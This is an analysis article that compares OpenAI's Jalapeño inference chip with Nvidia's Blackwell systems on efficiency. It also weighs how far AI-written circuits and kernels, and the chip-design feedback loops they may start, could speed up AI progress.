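In August, OpenAI tested the Jalapeño chip on complete AI workloads rather than individual circuits. On three public models, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 systems, which use Blackwell chips.

| Model | Nvidia system | Jalapeño, tokens per second per kilowatt | Nvidia, tokens per second per kilowatt | Ratio |
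|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.5 |

Jalapeño also completed requests 1.7 to 3.6 times as quickly as the Nvidia systems. OpenAI published one set of much larger ratios, from 54 to 104, for throughput at the fastest response speed the Nvidia systems could reach. The Nvidia systems produce very little at that speed (118 tokens per second per kilowatt on DeepSeek R1, a hundredth of their peak), so these ratios mostly reflect how far the systems were from their normal use.

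The power figures are the chips' official ratings: 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Jalapeño drew at most 550 watts, and using that figure would make its lead 27% larger, but the Nvidia chips may also have drawn less than their ratings. Neither calculation includes the rest of the system. Shan and colleagues report that 128 Jalapeño chips and their host computers need about 160 kilowatts. At 700 watts each, the chips account for 56% of that, so cutting their power by a given percentage would cut the total by only a little over half that percentage.

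Shan and colleagues saw the benchmark run, but OpenAI supplied the published numbers. They consider Blackwell an unfair comparison, because Jalapeño uses the newer HBM4 memory and will compete with Rubin, which also uses HBM4. They estimate that Nvidia's Rubin system delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the GB200 system. They still put Jalapeño ahead of Rubin's July results in performance per megawatt and roughly level in performance per dollar. The test used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, which are easier to tune for than the long exchanges of an AI agent.

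The rewritten circuits can explain only a small part of the lead over Blackwell, and the manufacturing process probably explains much more. TSMC makes Jalapeño on N3P, an improved 3-nanometre process, while Blackwell uses an improved process of the 5-nanometre generation. Moving from N5 to N3E cuts the power of logic by over 30%, which by itself allows more than 1.4 times as much work per watt. The gain between the two improved versions is probably smaller, and it doesn't help the memory. HBM4 adds bandwidth, and Jalapeño's architects saved energy by keeping data close to the cores that use it.

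OpenAI has not published how much power its rewrites saved. If they cut the power of the vector and matrix units by 12%, about as much as they cut the area, and those units use half of the chip's power, the chip would use 6% less power and do 1.06 times as much work per watt. Everything else would have to supply a factor of 1.6 to reach a lead of 1.7. OpenAI similarly credits the joint design of the chip, memory, network, software and rack.

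AI may have contributed more through software. The AI-written kernels that were 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the human experts' versions covered two parts of GPT-OSS: attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, and the mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only some of the model's parameters. Amdahl's law applies here too. If those parts took 40% of the running time, a share invented for illustration, and became 1.65 times as fast, the whole model would run about 1.19 times as fast. On those numbers, a few kernels would contribute three times as much as the circuit rewrites.

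Kernels also improve much faster than chips. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some response speeds in less than two weeks. Within eight days, the team went from running a model across 8 chips to running it across 32.

### Better models, better chips, better models

*Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* opens with the statement that OpenAI's models "are quickly improving the chips that power AI". This suggests a loop in which models design better chips, the chips provide more computing for the same money and electricity, and developers use that computing to train and run better models. If each cycle brought a larger gain than the last, AI progress would accelerate.

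In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) of Forethought, which researches the arrival of very capable AI, distinguish three such loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and programs that produce and run AI. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and the chip-equipment maker ASML. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips and chip factories.

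In practice, the loops differ mainly in how long an improvement takes to have an effect. A developer can use a better algorithm almost at once. A better chip design has to be manufactured and tested first, although existing factories can often make it. Increasing production requires new factories and machines, which take years to build. Jalapeño's kernels belong to the software loop, and the circuit rewrites for Jalapeño and AMD are a small part of the chip-technology loop.

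Whether a loop accelerates depends on how each gain compares with the one before. Suppose models make chips 5% better in the first round, and each later gain is r times the previous one. If r is 0.5, the gains are 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, and total about 10% however many rounds follow. If r is 1, every round brings 5%. If r is 1.2, progress accelerates, with later gains of 6%, 7.2% and 8.6%.

For RTL rewriting alone, r is probably far below 1. Epoch AI finds that developers have increased the computing used to train leading language models fivefold each year, so they add 5% about every 11 days. A model trained with 5% more computing would be barely better at chip design. OpenAI's models may well find larger savings in the next round, but their improvement will come mainly from larger budgets and better algorithms, and very little from the circuits they rewrote in this round.

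Jalapeño's role in the loop is also indirect. The chip only runs models, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and others for training, as Axios points out. Jalapeño could free some of those suppliers' chips for training. It could also generate the millions of practice answers that developers use to train models by reinforcement learning, and run the AI agents that help with research.

People who expect acceleration would say that rewriting multipliers is the wrong thing to measure. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* counts all research on chips as chip technology, including new transistors, memory, materials and factory machines. Those produce most of the 40% a year. If AI could do that research too, the gains per round might be many times larger than anything OpenAI and AMD have reported. AI could also supply far more labour than chip companies can hire and try ideas that engineers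 give low priority. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* calls the case for acceleration "more robust than most people realise", but it assumes that AI workers able to do such jobs will arrive and doesn't try to judge when.

The case against rests partly on delays. Jalapeño needs about 22 months from first RTL to first use. If each generation took that long, made chips 20% better, and had to finish before the next began, the gain would be about 10% a year. Even if models did all the work before tape-out instantly, the remaining 13 months would limit the gain to about 18% a year. Companies can overlap generations, but a team that starts a new chip before the last one is finished can't use the models that the last one will make possible. Chip research also has slow steps, because a laboratory has to make and test a new transistor or memory cell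 before anyone knows whether it works.

Chip research also has diminishing returns. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had about four decades earlier, in the early 1970s. The effort needed for the same rate of progress therefore grew by roughly 7% a year.

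Both sides can use this result. It shows that chip research gets steadily harder, so a fixed team of AI researchers would soon slow down. But difficulty rises by 7% a year, which is slow compared with the growth in AI computing. If useful AI research labour doubled every year, it would easily outpace that rise, at least until experiments, factories or physical limits held it back. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of chip research is thinking, which more AI can speed up, and how much is waiting for something to be built.

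The second generation of Jalapeño could provide some early evidence. Its designers have a working chip to start from and much stronger models than the team had in early 2025. If they cut the time from RTL to tape-out again but still need 13 months from tape-out to first use, those 13 months will take up an even larger share of the schedule.
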